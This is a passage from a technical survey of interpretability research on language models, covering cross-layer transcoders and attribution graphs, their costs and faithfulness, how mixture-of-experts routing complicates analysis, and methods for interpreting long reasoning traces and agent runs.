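The default pruning settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the arrows responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of arrows about 500-fold. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so researchers group latents with similar roles by hand.

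### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the graph, a group of "Dallas" latents activates "Texas" latents, and a group of "capital" latents activates "say a capital" latents. Both routes lead to "say Austin". A shortcut also runs from "Dallas" to "Austin" without passing through "Texas".

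To check the graph, the researchers changed latents in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" latents weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. They then suppressed "Texas" and added the "California" latents from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step, because a model that had only memorised the link from Dallas to Austin would not be expected to change its answer this way.

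### What the extra decoders cost

The first layer's latents in a 61-layer model like DeepSeek-V3 need 61 decoder matrices, the second layer's need 60, and so on down to one. That makes 61 × 62 / 2 = 1,891 matrices, against 61 for ordinary transcoders, or 31 times as many decoder weights for the same number of latents. The encoders stay the same size. With 30 million latents spread evenly over the layers, the total used for Haiku, the whole dictionary would have

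30,000,000 × 7,168 × (1 + 31) ≈ 6.9 trillion weights

This is about ten times as many as DeepSeek-V3 has, whereas ordinary transcoders with the same latents would have 430 billion.

Ameisen and colleagues estimated the compute needed to train latents for two of Google's open models, assuming one H100 chip running at half its peak speed. Training two million latents for Gemma 2 2B on a billion tokens would take roughly 210 hours, and training five million for Gemma 2 9B on three billion tokens would take 3,844 hours. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3, with 30 million latents and the 16 billion tokens used for Haiku, gives about 370,000 hours, or a fifth of the compute used to train the model itself.

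Using sparse kernels to skip the inactive latents would bring the fifth down to about 0.2%. Anthropic had not done this, partly because its activation function also sends training signals to some inactive latents. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) do part of this in *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library that looks up only the active latents' output directions once few enough latents are active. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with about a million latents for the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. Storing the activations in 8-bit form with further compression reduced disk use by up to a factor of 3.6, though the rounding introduced an error of 12.5%.

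Communication between chips is harder to avoid. Each chip holds a share of the latents, so the chips have to add up their partial predictions for every layer. According to Ameisen and colleagues, training a cross-layer transcoder multiplies the data each chip sends by the number of layers in the model, so the network is likely to become a bottleneck once sparse arithmetic has reduced the computation.

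Researchers have also looked for designs that keep the benefit but need fewer computing resources. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared several on GPT-2 at roughly equal parameter counts. Ordinary transcoders did somewhat worse than cross-layer ones, even with four times as many latents per layer. Skip transcoders, which add a linear path, had lower reconstruction error than ordinary ones but usually no better replacement scores. The researchers suspect that the linear path also carries errors forward from earlier layers. On Llama, skip transcoders gave some advantage, but less than cross-layer ones did.

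### How error builds up with depth

Researchers train these dictionaries on the original model's activations. When they replace every MLP block at once, the second replacement receives slightly wrong inputs from the first, which differ from the activations it was trained on. Its output is then less accurate, and the error grows through the later layers.

A rough model shows how much depth could matter. Suppose that each layer adds an error of size ε and passes on 1.05 times the error it received. After n layers the error is

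ε · (1.05ⁿ − 1) / 0.05

or 28ε after 18 layers and 372ε after 61. The factor of 1.05 is invented, and real errors partly cancel. But if errors grow at all on the way up, a good result on an 18-layer model is weak evidence about a model three times as deep.

Experiments on image models are consistent with this. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), an image classifier performed close to normal when transcoders replaced only its last few MLP blocks, but got worse when they replaced the MLP blocks in every layer and for all parts of the image. Cross-layer and ordinary transcoders gave very similar results.

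Agreement with the original model also depends on the prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a transcoder version of the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time on prompts from one family of tasks. The 50% agreement for the 18-layer model was measured on much more varied text.

For graphs of single prompts, the local replacement model avoids the build-up by adding the error terms back. Let f be the real MLP block, g the dictionary's version of it, and x the input on the prompt. In place of f, the local model computes

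g(x′) + [f(x) − g(x)]

where x′ is whatever input arrives. As long as nothing changes, x′ equals x and the result is exactly f(x). The bracket is a constant, however. If a researcher changes a latent lower down, x′ moves and the true error moves with it, but the correction stays where it was. The match with the original's output may therefore not survive even a small change.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how quickly the local replacement model diverges from the original by making the same small changes in both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The disagreement compounded from layer to layer. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on the direction of the effects and considerably worse on their size. Ameisen and colleagues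 suspect that freezing the rescaling between blocks causes much of the error in size, in which case more latents would not help.

### Can the dictionary skip steps?

A latent that can write to every later layer can also write the result of a computation before the model has done it. The LessWrong post *Cross Layer Transcoders are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a network that the researchers wired by hand. The network computes

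(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Four neurons in the first layer work out the two XORs, and one neuron in the second layer checks that both are true. The second layer has to read the first, so the real circuit has two steps.

Both kinds of transcoder, trained on all 16 possible inputs, reconstructed the network perfectly. The ordinary transcoder's second layer read the XOR results, as the real neuron does. The cross-layer transcoder used no second-layer latents. Instead, four of its first-layer latents each activated on one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer, so its graph shows one step for a computation that the network does in two.

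The penalty formula explains why training favors latents that write to many layers. The penalty depends on the length of a latent's output directions joined into one vector, so a latent that writes one unit to each of N layers has a penalty of about √N, while N separate latents would have a total penalty of about N. Over 61 layers, that is about 8 against 61, and the tanh further reduces the penalty for the extra writing.

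Lookup tables grow quickly, which limits the shortcut. With ten XORs instead of two, a table needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 latents for the true cases alone, while the step-by-step version needs 21 neurons. The dictionary's size and its supply of training examples would stop the shortcut. The sparsity penalty would not, because it applies only to active latents, and just one of the 1,024 would be active at a time.

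The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the researchers' cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many latents active at the first layer as at later ones, while ordinary transcoders trained the same way had about equal numbers. In Gemma 2 2B, latents in the first two layers made nearly all the contribution to the output in cross-layer graphs, while in ordinary graphs the contribution grew steadily with depth. A dictionary would produce this pattern if it skipped steps, but also if it correctly merged repeated latents into their first appearance.

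Their best example is the MIT software licence, which contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B has learned the text and predicts "sell". With ordinary transcoders, the graph shows latents for words about selling and latents for present-tense verbs combining to produce "sell". The verb latents were also active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of verbs and on none of 20 controls, and turning them down made the model predict "selling". The cross-layer transcoder had no matching verb latents. Its graph ran almost directly from the licence's words to the answer, which makes the prediction look like pure memorisation.

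The researchers say they don't know which account is right. Gemma may have memorised the phrase, in which case the ordinary transcoders added a step that the model doesn't perform. One commenter thought the case showed only that this dictionary lacked a latent. Another suggested testing the hand-wired network on inputs outside the original 16, since a wrong circuit matters mainly when it gives wrong predictions in new situations. That would be a better test than comparing two dictionaries.

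The simplest proposed fix is to penalize each output direction separately. A commenter who tried this on Qwen3 saw little change in how the active latents were spread over the layers, which is also weak evidence against the √N explanation. Another fix is to let each latent write only to its own layer and the next four. For DeepSeek-V3, this would need 295 decoder matrices instead of the full design's 1,891. The researchers had not trained such a dictionary. It could still skip steps within its window, and some of the long chains of duplicates would return.

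### What intervention checks can show

Changing a latent in the original model only partly tests a graph, because some of the result is guaranteed. When Ameisen and colleagues change a cross-layer latent, they choose a range of layers, fix the MLP outputs there at the values the change implies, and run the remaining layers normally. Suppose the graph claims that A activates B, B activates C, and C raises the probability of a word. Suppressing A weakens B almost automatically, because the arrow from A to B is a sum of fixed multiplications that the experiment reproduces. The experiment is more informative about whether C also weakens and the word becomes less likely. If the dictionary has skipped a step between A and B, the experiment can miss it.

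The checks are also coarse. Researchers usually change whole groups of latents, often push them to negative multiples of their normal values, and report the range of layers with the biggest effect. Across 20 prompts, one latent's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first latent, so the graphs are fairly predictive on average. But tests of single latents often find no effect. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that when latents were removed one at a time from cross-layer transcoders, an average of only 185 had any effect in Gemma 2 2B and 255 in Llama 3.2 1B. A latent with no measurable effect may be irrelevant, or other latents may duplicate its function.

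Most of these problems don't undermine the Dallas experiment, because the researchers checked the model's final answer and changed it to one they had predicted. The evidence for the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" is weaker, because the graph looks the same whether the model uses that route or the dictionary has absorbed a "Texas" step.

### The largest models traced so far

The most capable models that researchers have traced are closed. The 2025 studies used Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, its leading model in February 2026, lists attribution graphs among its practical tools for investigating particular behaviours before release. Anthropic has not published the size or depth of either model.

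Among open models, researchers have gone deepest without cross-layer transcoders.

| Model | Layers | What the graphs are made of | Decoder matrices a full cross-layer transcoder needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | The model's own neurons | 2,080 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | Ordinary transcoders | 820 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | Cross-layer transcoders | 351 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | Cross-layer transcoders | 136 |

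The Qwen3-32B graphs come from *ADAG* (2026), which speeds up the neuron method of Arora and colleagues and spreads the model over several chips. On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it traced 10,000 arithmetic prompts in about six hours on four chips, or roughly nine chip-seconds per prompt. A graph built from neurons cannot skip a step that the model takes, but it also doesn't merge repeated steps, so every layer that repeats "Copenhagen" adds its own neurons to the graph.

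## What changes when the model is a mixture of experts?

The open models that researchers have traced in most detail, such as Qwen3-32B, are dense. The largest open models are mixtures of experts, in which the token determines which neurons run. Explanations of these models also have to cover the choice of experts, and some methods that work on dense models fail on mixtures of experts.

### How the router picks experts

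For a token with vector x, the router gives expert i the score

zᵢ = rᵢ · x

where rᵢ is a learned router vector. The layer selects the k experts with the highest scores, converts those scores into weights that sum to 1, and adds up the experts' outputs:

gᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) for the selected experts, and 0 for all others

y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

The sum over j covers only the selected experts. Some models apply the softmax to all the scores before selecting, and DeepSeek-V3 doesn't use a softmax.

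Without a correction, training tends to send most tokens to a few experts. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) describes DeepSeek-V3's correction, which adds a bias to each expert's score before the selection. During training, the bias goes up for experts that receive fewer tokens than their share and down for those that receive more. Some routing choices therefore depend on both the text and how many tokens each expert received during training.

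DeepSeek-V3 has about 30.5 million neurons in its 58 MoE layers. Each token uses 9 experts per layer (8 routed and 1 shared), with 2,048 neurons each, so the active experts hold about 1.07 million neurons, or 3.5% of the total. There are about 410 trillion ways to choose 8 of a layer's 256 routed experts, roughly 28 times the number of tokens in the model's training text, so most combinations have never occurred at any given layer. Researchers therefore have to explain the experts one by one instead of studying each combination as a separate MLP block. This is reasonable within a layer because the experts' outputs are added together.

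### What stops working

Many methods assume that a neuron has a value on every token. The circuit tests on Llama 3.1 8B, for example, set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation. In DeepSeek-V3, a routed expert processes on average one token in 32, and its neurons have no activation on the rest. If those missing activations count as zeros, a neuron's average is about 1/32 of its average over the tokens the expert did process. The same circuit can get quite different scores depending on which average is used.

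Gradients are a bigger problem because they can miss the influence of an expert that was nearly selected. Suppose a layer selects two of three experts, and their scores are 3 for A, 2.01 for B and 2 for C. The weights are then 0.73 for A, 0.27 for B and 0 for C. A gradient measures the effect of a vanishingly small change, which in C's score has no effect, so gradient attribution gives C zero influence. But if C's score rises by 0.02, C replaces B and gets a weight of 0.27. Ahrac and colleagues describe the same effect in training, where an unselected expert's router vector gets no gradient from the model's prediction loss.

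One remedy is to freeze the router's choice of experts and the weights it assigns them at their original values, as attribution graphs already do with attention patterns. For one token, a DeepSeek-V3 mixture-of-experts layer then behaves like an ordinary MLP with 18,432 neurons. The graph shows what the selected experts did but not why the router selected them, and its predictions can fail if an intervention changes the selection.

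The choice of experts should be easier to explain than attention, however. An attention score multiplies two activations, so its explanation is a table of pairs of latents. A router score involves only one activation, so its explanation is a list. If a dictionary describes x as a sum of latents with values aₘ and directions dₘ, the reason the router preferred expert i to expert j is

zᵢ − zⱼ = Σₘ aₘ (rᵢ − rⱼ) · dₘ + terms for the bias and the reconstruction error

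A full explanation would also have to compare the selected experts with the ones that just missed.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) showed that SAE latents carry much of the information about which experts the router selects. It used the latents to predict the selected experts in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that runs 4 of 32 experts on each token, and reached an average F1 score of 0.73. The prediction was weakest at the layer where the SAE had the highest reconstruction error.

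### One transcoder or many

A transcoder for a whole MoE layer has to reproduce the behavior of every expert and also the router, because it receives only the layer's input. Its target output also changes abruptly wherever a small change in the input swaps one expert for another. The alternative is a small transcoder for each expert, which runs only when the router selects that expert.

In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) tested the idea at one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a Google model that runs 8 of 128 routed experts on each token. They gave each expert a dictionary of 512 latents, at most four of which could be active at once. For comparison, they also trained dictionaries tied to positions in the router's ranking, such as one for whichever expert scored highest, and dictionaries that they reshuffled among the experts for every text.

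| How the dictionaries are assigned | Latents stored | SAE: variance explained | Transcoder: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per expert | 65,536 | 51.8% | 43.2% |
| One per router rank, large | 65,536 | 48.1% | 34.7% |
| One per router rank, small | 4,096 | 45.8% | 37.1% |
| One per expert, reshuffled for every text | 65,536 | 38.7% | 11.8% |

The dictionaries tied to experts did best in both tasks, and their lead was larger when they had to predict an expert's output from its input. One reason is that each expert in this model has only 704 neurons, so its outputs span at most a quarter of the 2,816 dimensions it writes into. A dictionary for one expert only has to cover that subspace. Experts in DeepSeek-V3 are limited in the same way, to at most 2,048 of 7,168 dimensions.

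After a short training run of ten million tokens, even the best transcoder left more than half of the variance unexplained. Bistras and Johnson did not test whether the latents are readable or how much the replacement harms the model's predictions. They also did not train the most obvious alternative, a single dictionary for the layer's summed output. Their version took 10% to 16% more chip time to train than the large rank-based one, although it checks far fewer latents per token.

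Researchers can avoid this choice by using the experts' own neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) built attribution graphs from neurons in dense models. These graphs had lower replacement scores than graphs from Google's transcoders but higher scores than graphs from another common transcoder design. The 13 public transcoders in the study are also all for dense models. Tigges and colleagues traced links between individual neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts, but to work out what each neuron does, not to explain a whole output. Companies may have traced their own MoE models without publishing the results.

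### Are experts meaningful units?

DeepSeek-V3 has 14,848 routed experts. A few people could read a short description of each one, whereas nobody could read the labels of a billion latents. Treating each expert as one unit is therefore attractive, provided that a short description can capture what an expert does.

Herbst and colleagues argue that individual neurons are easier to interpret in mixture-of-experts (MoE) models than in dense ones. They compared neurons in 12 dense and MoE models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and LaTeX commands. For each concept, they trained classifiers that could use only between 1 and 64 neurons, and the MoE models' advantage was largest with a single neuron. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about one billion parameters per token, beat a dense model from the same family that uses seven billion. Among the MoE models, those that run a smaller share of their experts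 did better. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts, scored below Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a sixteenth.

The comparison favours the MoE models in two ways. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens the router sends to it, and this sorting can make neurons look more selective than they are. They also reported the best result for each concept, chosen from 1,024 experts in OLMoE but only a few dozen layers in a dense model. In a separate check, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units whose strongest activation falls on a particular two-word phrase. They found such neurons in Gemma 4 26B-A4B for 20.1% of phrases, compared with almost none for neurons in dense models and 75.6% for dictionary latents.

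Herbst and colleagues then labelled whole experts. For each one, they collected the 20 passages where its weighted output was largest and had a language model write a one-sentence description. Another model used the description to distinguish 10 passages where the expert was active from 10 where other experts were active. F1 was above 0.8 for most experts. The descriptions were narrow. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

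They also wrote new sentences to fit the descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts. In most cases, the matching expert was the largest contributor in its layer to the expected word, or among the eight largest. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so being among the eight largest shows little more than that the router selected the expert. Better evidence comes from sentences written for other experts, where the router did not select the expert in 80% of cases.

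Zhuo and colleagues reached a similar view by another route, using their million-latent SAEs for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Because a layer's output is a weighted sum of expert outputs, the value of an active latent splits exactly into one term per expert:

a = Σᵢ gᵢ (e · Eᵢ(x)) + c

At layer 30, the expert with the highest router weight had 23% of the weight on average, while the expert that contributed most to a latent supplied 51% of the positive contributions. Depending on the layer, 57% to 62% of latents had exactly one expert that supplied at least a fifth of their activation on average.

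The latents that an expert drives often share a theme. About 87% of the latents sampled for one expert concerned Java development, compared with 1.9% of those sampled for the other experts. Other experts focused on front-end web development, geometry, or arithmetic and polynomials. Some experts had no single theme, such as expert 72, which covered both algorithms and physical exercise.

Lasy and colleagues think that experts typically respond to a mixture of topics, as expert 72 does. For each expert in one layer of gpt-oss-20b and one of OLMoE, they took the 20 latents that best predicted its selection and grouped all the latents' descriptions into about 50 topics. If each expert had a single domain, its latents should fall into one topic, but they fell into about 11 on average, compared with 16.6 for latents chosen at random. One expert responded to both C preprocessor directives and spices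 and herbs.

They suggest that two topics which rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, just as features share neurons in superposition. Load balancing may also work against a one-to-one match between experts and topics, because spreading the tokens of a batch with few topics evenly over the experts means splitting each topic among several of them. This may affect DeepSeek-V3 too, since it has an extra training term that encourages each text to spread its tokens evenly.

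The counts depend on how finely the researchers divided the topics. An expert specialized in Java could have latents for import statements, databases and Android screens, and these might well fall into three different topics. The grouping could therefore account for part of the large gap between eleven topics and one.

Herbst and colleagues reported a score of 0.8 for their labelling method, but when Lasy and colleagues reran it, they got an F1 of only 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. Most of the difference probably comes from the test. Always answering "active" scores 0.67 on a test with equal numbers of positive and negative passages, but only 0.26 on the test Lasy and colleagues used, which had 15 positive passages and 85 negative ones. They also did not select the passages with the strongest activity. Their own method, which describes an expert through the latents that predict its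 selection, scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE. On gpt-oss-20b, fewer than half of its predictions that an expert was active were correct.

| Study | What describes the expert | Models | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbst and colleagues | Passages where its output is largest | OLMoE-1B-7B, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Most experts fit one narrow description |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Latents it mainly drives | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mostly narrow themes, sometimes two per expert |
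| Lasy and colleagues | Latents that predict its selection | OLMoE-1B-7B, gpt-oss-20b | About 11 topics for 20 latents |

These findings are compatible if an expert has one or two main functions but also runs on many tokens where it does little. Every token must go to a fixed number of experts, whether or not that many are useful. In the measurements by Zhuo and colleagues, the lowest-weighted of the eight selected experts had 7.4% of the router weight, but the smallest of the eight contributions to a latent averaged only 0.5%. A label based on the tokens where an expert contributes most would then describe its largest effects reasonably well but be a poor guide to when it runs. The label is also very short for what it covers, since each expert in that study drove about 10,000 latents on average.

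### What the router's weights reveal

Researchers can also learn about an expert from its router vector. Ahrac and colleagues show that whenever the router sends a token to an expert, training adjusts both the router vector and the expert's input weights along that token's vector x. Both should therefore come to reflect the tokens the expert received during training.

They checked this on the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia titles in three trained models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In all three, an expert's neurons received larger inputs when its router score was higher. In OLMoE, they also removed the part of the experts' input along the router vector, while keeping the selection fixed. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical control direction. The latents that get an expert selected are therefore probably among those that drive its neurons,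 so a graph with frozen routing may still contain many of them.

How much we can learn about an expert from its router vector depends on how developers balance the load across experts. An older method adds a penalty for uneven use to the training loss, which adjusts every router vector on every token. Ahrac and colleagues trained two one-billion-parameter models that differed only in the balancing method. The average similarity between router vectors was 0.57 to 0.63 with the penalty, depending on the layer, and 0.13 to 0.32 with the bias method. When router vectors all point in similar directions, they provide less information about individual experts.

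To test how much of routing this history explains, they replaced the learned router with running averages of the tokens each expert had received. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, rose from 15.01 to 15.40. The router therefore largely sends tokens to experts that have already processed similar ones. Quality fell mostly on rare tokens and on those lying between experts, so this account is least accurate for the rare concepts that dictionaries also tend to miss.

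### Designs meant to make experts readable

Developers could also build the experts to be interpretable from the start. In an ordinary MoE layer, every selected expert adds to all the coordinates of the output. In *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), each of 768 experts instead produces a single number for its own coordinate, and 38 experts run on each token.

The experiments used small 19-layer models trained on ten billion tokens. A language model described the output coordinates and tested the descriptions on new passages. The score corrects for vague descriptions that would fit any coordinate.

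| Model | Loss | Readability of output coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.45 | 0.375 |
| Ordinary MoE | 2.22 | 0.268 |
| One coordinate per expert | 2.42 | 0.523 |

The coordinates of the ordinary MoE model were no more readable than random directions. This does not contradict the results on expert neurons, because the coordinates are different units. The new design made them about as readable as the latents of an SAE trained on the dense model, but gave up most of the improvement in loss that makes mixtures of experts worth using. Part of that gap comes from size, since the ordinary MoE model had a third more parameters and did 3.3% more computation per token. The separation also holds only inside one layer, and later layers can mix the coordinates again.

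*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) studies a model with 1,024 single-neuron experts in each of eight layers. The router places tokens and experts in a shared 64-dimensional space and selects the experts nearest each token. Moving a token in this space towards an expert that promotes words about time raised the probability of such words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts. Blocking a single geographic expert lowered the probability of place names by 23%, but blocking a single expert had almost no effect for two of the four categories tested.

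When Ternovtsii and Bilak inspected these experts, they found that only 15% were clear specialists and about 65% were moderately polysemantic, although they call the experts monosemantic by construction because each reads one direction and writes one direction. Ordinary routers allowed similar steering, so the shared space mainly makes experts easier to find. Steering also ran into the routing problem described above. Pushing towards two experts in the same layer changed the scores of all the experts there, and the effect on time words fell from +567% to +41%.

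### Small open models and the largest ones

So far, the mixture-of-experts design has made individual parts of a model somewhat easier to describe but whole computations harder to trace. Expert neurons look easier to interpret than dense ones, though it is uncertain by how much, and each expert's share of a latent can be calculated exactly. But nobody has published transcoders that can replace all the layers of a large MoE model, and freezing the routing leaves out part of the explanation.

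The studies of expert labels used models with at most 30 billion parameters. Herbst and colleagues left out DeepSeek-V3 because they lacked the memory to run it, though they expect their findings to hold there. They found that models running a smaller fraction of their experts have cleaner neurons and more specialized experts. The sparsest model they tested runs 1 in 16 of its experts, while DeepSeek-V3 runs 1 in 32 and Kimi K3 1 in 56. If the trend continues that far, the experts in these larger models should be more specialized and have cleaner neurons.

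However, larger models also represent more features, and the number of experts has not grown nearly as fast. If DeepSeek-V3 had 16 million latents per layer, divided among its experts in the proportions that Zhuo and colleagues found, each expert would drive roughly 80,000 of them. A one-sentence label for an expert would leave out far more than it does in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Shared experts are another gap in the evidence. Qwen3-30B-A3B has none, and Bistras and Johnson left Gemma's out of their experiment. DeepSeek-V3's shared expert processes every token, so the router does not narrow its inputs, and its 2,048 neurons per layer may be as hard to interpret as those of a dense model.

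## How can long texts and agent runs be interpreted?

An attribution graph explains one next token, usually after a prompt of a few dozen tokens. Frontier models now read texts thousands of times longer. They also work as agents and can spend hours on one task, writing out their reasoning and calling software tools.

### How the work grows with the text

The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has about 235 active latents per token, and attention can link each token to itself and every earlier token. A text a thousand times longer therefore has a thousand times as many active latents and about a million times as many token pairs.

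| Quantity | 100 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents | 23,500 | 23.5 million |
| Pairs of tokens that attention can link | 5,050 | 5.0 billion |

Researchers can cap the size of an attribution graph. With a limit of 7,500 nodes, the graph for a 100,000-token text would have about one node for every 13 tokens. That may be enough when the output depends on one passage, such as a date in a contract, but it would work badly when the output depends a little on everything, as it might if a model has gradually concluded from a long conversation that the user is a child.

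### Causes that run through the written text

At each step, the software around a model draws one token at random according to the model's next-token probabilities and adds it to the input for the next step. Suppose a model writes a 4,000-token solution to a maths problem, and the graph for the final answer leads back to an early sentence, "Let's convert this to decimal first." The graph ends there because it treats all earlier text as given. To find out why the model wrote that sentence, researchers need another graph for an earlier token, and perhaps more for tokens before that. Even a perfect graph could explain only why "decimal" had a probability of, say, 30%, not why the software drew it.

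Earlier tokens also influence later ones through activations. When a model processes a token, it stores the keys and values it computed there, and attention can read them thousands of tokens later. The model can therefore work something out at one token and use it much later without writing it down.

In an agent run, the results of tool calls, such as the contents of a file or a web page, come from outside the model, so no account of the model's computation can explain why a file contained what it did. Very long runs also go through compaction, in which a summary replaces earlier text that no longer fits in the context window. The model can then no longer attend to the original words.

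### Resampling sentences

Researchers can reduce the number of pieces to analyse by studying sentences instead of tokens. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) measured how much each sentence in a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, affects the answer. The study used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and ten maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. It used one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, and these 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

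To test a sentence S, they cut the solution just before it and had the model continue 100 times, which gave a new sentence T in place of S each time. They also had the model continue 100 times with S in place. They then discarded the continuations in which T meant much the same as S, judging by a separate model that scores the similarity of sentences. The importance of S is the KL divergence between the two sets of final answers:

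importance(S) = KL( answers when T differs from S ‖ answers when S is kept )

One problem asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model started towards 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five hexadecimal digits, but the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. The expected share of correct answers fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. The model eventually reached the right answer, 19.

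An older technique interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer. It misses the importance of sentence 13 because the model has not yet done the calculation that the sentence starts. Across the 20 solutions, forced answers made calculations look most important, while resampling gave more weight to sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt.

Resampling identifies the sentences that mattered without looking inside the model, so Bogdan and colleagues added two methods that do. In one, they searched for attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, which they call receiver heads. The same heads tended to concentrate this way on different problems, and removing them hurt accuracy more than removing random heads. The 16 most concentrated heads also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. But randomly chosen heads correlated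 at 0.45, so much of this agreement isn't specific to receiver heads. A sentence's position in the text also affects the scores.

Their other method blocks all attention to one sentence, leaves the rest of the text unchanged, and measures how much the predictions for later tokens change. This measures only the sentence's direct effect, while resampling also captures the effect of what the sentence led the model to write. In the hexadecimal problem, blocking attention to sentence 12, where the model decided to recheck its answer of 20, changed the predictions for sentence 43, where it noticed the conflict with 19, and sentence 66, where it explained the mistake.

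Blocking and resampling agree only loosely on which sentences matter. The rank correlation between their effects averaged 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, since the two methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy, but at 0.20 one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. Blocking attention also creates conditions that did not occur in training. Resampling can miss the influence of a redundant sentence. If the model would have reached the same plan two sentences later anyway, replacing the first mention appears to have no effect, even though the original solution relied on it.

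If each continuation is as long as the text it replaces, testing every sentence of an average solution by resampling requires generating about 30 million tokens, about 7,200 times as many as the solution contains. The total grows with the square of the solution's length, so a 100,000-token chain of thought would require about 17 billion tokens.

### Averaging over a turn

Dictionaries can also be adapted to larger units. Ordinary SAEs often recover only concepts that are noisy, very local or tied to particular tokens, according to *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026). On a long text, such SAEs give a researcher thousands of facts about wording and few about what the model is doing. The paper uses the sequential nature of language to train better SAEs.

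The June 2026 *Circuits Updates* from Ayonrinde and Lindsey include a simple alternative by Der, Kamath and Thompson, from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They average the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation, meaning one message from the user or the assistant, and train an SAE to rebuild the average:

x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

If 64 latents are active at a time, a turn-averaged SAE gives 64 values to read for a 1,000-token turn, while an ordinary SAE gives 64,000. The researchers trained both kinds of SAE on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using a million real chatbot conversations. In one test, the assistant incorrectly said that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The ordinary SAE's most active latents concerned arithmetic and digits, while the turn-averaged SAE's most active latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

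Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the turn-averaged SAE with the ordinary one. Given a turn's latents, it picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with the turn-averaged SAE and 95% with the ordinary SAE, whose latents often reveal particular phrases. When asked which set of latents described the turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged set 77% of the time. The researchers report that the improvement held on turns 150 times longer than the average in training.

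Averaging over a turn dilutes anything brief. A latent's direction that is present at full strength on only 30 tokens of a 3,000-token turn has 1% of that strength in the average, so a dictionary that keeps only the strongest latents will probably drop it. The average also discards order, so it can't show whether a model had doubts before or after it acted. Turn-averaged SAEs are therefore more useful for finding turns worth studying than for explaining a particular decision. The published test covers one layer of a seven-billion-parameter chat model. Goodfire's dictionaries for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model trained to reason at length, also cover only one layer.

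### Reasoning that the model does not write down

Sentence resampling can find a decisive step only if the model has written it. Researchers measure how much a model can do without writing by its no-chain-of-thought (no-CoT) time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes in half of its attempts without written reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that this horizon had doubled roughly every year.

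OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, broke that trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates its horizon at 8 minutes to an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate for the earlier GPT-5.5 was about 3 minutes. At one doubling a year, the increase would have taken two to four years. The same research group, using data up to April 2026, had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. The UK AI Security Institute estimated Astra's horizon at 30 minutes, on mathematics only.

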